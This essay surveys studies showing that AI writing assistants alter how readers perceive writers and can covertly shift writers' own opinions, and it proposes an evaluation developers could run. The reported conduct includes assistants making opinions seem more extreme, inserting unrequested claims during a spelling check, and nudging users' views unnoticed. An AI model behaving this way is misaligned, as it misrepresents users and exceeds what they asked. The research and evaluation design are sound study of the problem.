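Strangers can say what a text's author seems to be like, even though they can't tell whether the text sounds like that person. The largest test of this is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons in bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

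Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs, chosen at random. The writers had to edit it until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were small. They then chose which of the two versions they would use to explain their opinion to someone. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest.

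Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing who wrote them or that AI was involved. They rated each one on 29 dimensions covering the writer's political opinion, personality, emotions and background, and the quality of the writing. The researchers left out cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers presumably wouldn't have sent the AI version. The AI-assisted paragraphs differed from the writers' own on all 29 dimensions. The table shows some of the differences on scales from 0 to 100.

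| How the writer or text seemed | Average change with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

With AI, writers also seemed more educated, richer, and more likely to be native English speakers. The odds that a reader would put them in a higher education band were 5.3 times as great, enough to raise a 50% chance to 84%.

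When the researchers compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves, the AI versions gave a less accurate picture than the writers' own paragraphs. Some of the changes AI made to readers' impressions are what anyone would expect from clearer writing, and a writer's own paragraph may misrepresent her too, since a nervous writer might sound less sure than she is. AI also made writers seem more alike, mostly by changing the ones who had sounded least sure. Writers who seemed unsure in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points in how confident they seemed, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three.

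The full-paragraph results matter most for feedback on drafts, because the model had no draft in the other cases. Averaged over the 20 scales that ran from 0 to 100, readers' ratings moved by 10.5 points when the model had only a number and 10.2 when it had bullet points. When it had the writer's whole paragraph, they moved by 6.0 points if it was asked to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 if it was asked to "rewrite" it. Having a complete draft roughly halved the distortion. The study didn't test requests to correct spelling, which would probably cause less distortion.

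Readers' impressions can affect what they do. In a later experiment, people divided 20p between themselves and the author of a paragraph. They were told that the author would receive three times the amount they gave and could send some back. They gave about 1.6p more to authors who had used AI. The difference was 2.5p for the paragraphs AI had changed most and 0.6p for those it had changed least. Readers were also more persuaded by the most distorted paragraphs. AI changed weak writing the most, so some of this extra trust may be a response to better paragraphs.

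### Warnings, prompts and reranking

Röttger and colleagues tried three ways to deal with the distortion. First, they showed some of a new group of 669 writers an on-screen warning that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds. These writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a version. They didn't edit noticeably more than writers who saw no warning, and they chose the AI version about as often.

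Next, the researchers told the model itself to keep the writer's position as it was, and explained that most writers dislike seeming more extreme. This made little difference. The AI paragraphs seemed 6.2 points more extreme than the writers' own, compared with 7.4 points without the instruction, and that difference could be due to chance.

The third method, reranking, worked better. The model wrote ten versions of a paragraph. One predictor, trained on the earlier ratings, estimated how extreme readers would find each version, and another estimated how extreme they would find the writer's own paragraph. The system then showed the writer the version whose estimate was closest to that of their own paragraph. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%.

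Readers tended to find the same paragraphs extreme, confident and clear, so choosing less extreme versions also gave up some of the confidence and clarity that writers liked. A company that tunes its assistant to maximize acceptance would therefore have a reason to avoid this method. The trade-off may be milder in ordinary editing. The model in this experiment had only bullet points, so the system had to guess how the writer's paragraph would read. An assistant with a full draft can keep the writer's "should" instead of guessing how strong a word she would have used.

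### Does approval mean consent?

Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers in the main study how they would feel about each kind of distortion, on a scale where 50 was neutral. Writers welcomed AI making their writing clearer (81 on average) but disliked seeming more extreme (35). They also generally objected to changes in their apparent emotions and background. Most of them still preferred paragraphs that, on average, had these effects.

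The writers who chose the AI version may have been legitimately exercising ownership of their work. They had already written their own paragraphs, so the choice saved them no work. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better, and people do sometimes recognize their own view in someone else's words. A writer can also dislike a side effect of the AI version and accept it for the sake of clarity. Writers who were warned about the risk made the same choice, which fits this reading. An assistant that withheld the clearer paragraph to protect them would be paternalistic.

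But the warnings described only what AI "tends" to do, not what it had done to the writer's own paragraph, such as changing "probably" to "clearly". Writers find it very hard to read their own opinions as a stranger would. They also had only two versions to choose from, so anyone who wanted the clearer sentences without the stronger opinion had to edit, and few people would bother after writing three paragraphs for a survey. They chose immediately after reading, and their choice had no consequences, whereas someone sending the paragraph to an employer might have checked it more carefully.

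Both readings can be right because what the assistant may do and whether the writer's voice survived are separate questions. Her approval settles the first question, so if she says she wants the new version, she can send it even if every reader finds it unlike her. But her approval is weak evidence that her voice survived, since the participants in both studies approved of texts that differed measurably from their own. It is even weaker evidence that she agreed to a particular change. An assistant can get better evidence by naming the change: "Your draft says the council 'should' reopen the pool, and this version says it 'must'. Which do you mean?" Röttger and colleagues didn't test warnings this specific, so we don't know how many writers would have changed their minds after seeing one.

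### When the writer's opinion moves too

Comparing a text with its author's opinion also assumes that the opinion didn't change during the writing. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text on one side of the question. They were twice as likely as people without the assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say they held the same opinion.

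A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It had 2,582 participants and covered issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. When surveyed after writing, people's opinions had again moved toward the assistant's. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, people were unaware of the change, and explaining the assistant's bias to them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift.

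In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and by analysing records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused, typically for about two seconds, and often before the writer had finished thinking. Writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of searching for an idea of their own. Topics from the suggestions turned up in the essays even when the researchers controlled for text writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

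In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately made the assistant biased, and it suggested words while people were still writing, so the results don't show that a grammar check on a finished letter changes the writer's political opinions. A changed opinion also isn't always a loss, since people often work out what they think by writing, and a good question from a tutor can change a student's mind. But the student knows that the tutor asked the question, while these writers didn't realize that the assistant had influenced them. So a writer who says "Yes, that's what I think" may be comparing the text with an opinion she got from it. To find out, a researcher has to record her opinion before she sees any suggestions.

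### An evaluation a developer could run

A company could test its assistant with all three judges. It would need several hundred drafts that have never been online, so that no model has trained on them, and it should not use them to improve the assistant. Each writer would also supply earlier writing of the same kind, such as past letters if the draft is a letter. The writers should include people who write in a dialect or a second language, as well as unconfident writers, whose writing AI changes the most.

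Before seeing any edits, the writers would say what they mean the draft to claim, how sure they are, and which odd phrases are deliberate. The woman with the soldering iron could mark "never wrote nothing down" as a phrase to keep. The company could then check the edits against these answers, which no one could reconstruct afterwards.

The assistant would then edit each draft under a series of increasingly broad requests. A professional copyeditor should do the same job, because even a perfect correction can change how readers see a writer. Correct spelling, for example, will probably make the writer seem better educated. Only a comparison with the copyeditor's versions shows how much of the change in readers' impressions came from unnecessary editing.

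| Request | What should change | What would count as a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Check the spelling and grammar" | Errors | Any change to a claim, its certainty or a phrase the writer marked |
| "Tighten this" | Length | A missing claim that the assistant didn't list |
| "Make it more professional" | Casual wording | A stronger or weaker opinion |
| "Rewrite this" | Most of the sentences | A new fact, feeling or opinion |

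Two editors who don't know which version came from the assistant would count the violations. They should also count the errors the assistant missed, since an assistant that returned every draft unchanged would otherwise get a perfect score.

For the text measure, the company could calculate how much of the writer's distinctiveness an edit keeps:

share kept = (*E* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

*D* is the draft's similarity to the writer's earlier work, *E* is the edited version's similarity to it, and *F* is the average similarity of other people's drafts on the same subject and in the same genre. If *D* is 0.74, *E* is 0.70 and *F* is 0.62, the edit has kept 0.08 of the draft's 0.12 lead over other people's drafts, or about two-thirds. A single short draft gives a very unreliable figure, so only the average over many drafts is worth reporting, preferably with a repeat measurement using a second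 embedding that depends less on topic. As the missing spaces after commas showed, a spelling check may lower the score for good reasons, so it is again fair to compare the assistant's score with the copyeditor's.

In a test of whether the voice survived, strangers would each see one version of a draft and rate how confident, warm, angry and educated the writer seems. Friends or colleagues would see both versions without labels and say which sounds more like the person they know. Malik and Awan call for tests of human recognition, but nobody seems to have run one on ordinary AI edits.

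The writers would judge the edits about a week later, when the relief of having a finished page has worn off. They would see the draft and the edited version side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and choose one to send. They would then see a list of the changes and could reverse any of them. If a writer chooses the edited version but reverses four changes, the company learns much more than it would from her choice alone. She should also state her opinion again, so the company can compare it with what she said at the start.

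The company has to decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. For spelling checks, it could require no altered claims in 300 drafts. An assistant that alters claims in 1% of drafts would still have roughly a 5% chance of passing, and at that rate it would alter claims in about 10,000 of every million letters it checked.

The company could require that readers' ratings of confidence differ from those for the copyeditor's version by no more than two points out of 100, with the whole margin of error inside that limit. An estimated difference of 1.2 points with a margin from −0.5 to 2.9 would fail, even though it isn't statistically significant, because the true difference might be nearly three points. This rule stops a company from passing by recruiting too few readers.

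A pass would mean that this version of the assistant usually stays within the request for the kinds of writing in the test. It wouldn't show whether a particular writer's page still sounds like her, and a fail wouldn't be a reason for her to reject an edit she likes. Suppose the woman asks for a spelling check and the page comes back with "a lasting reminder of his legacy" in it. The editors count a violation, and her cousin says at once that she didn't write it. If she reads the list of changes a week later and decides she wants that sentence, she should keep it, even though the assistant still failed to limit itself to spelling.
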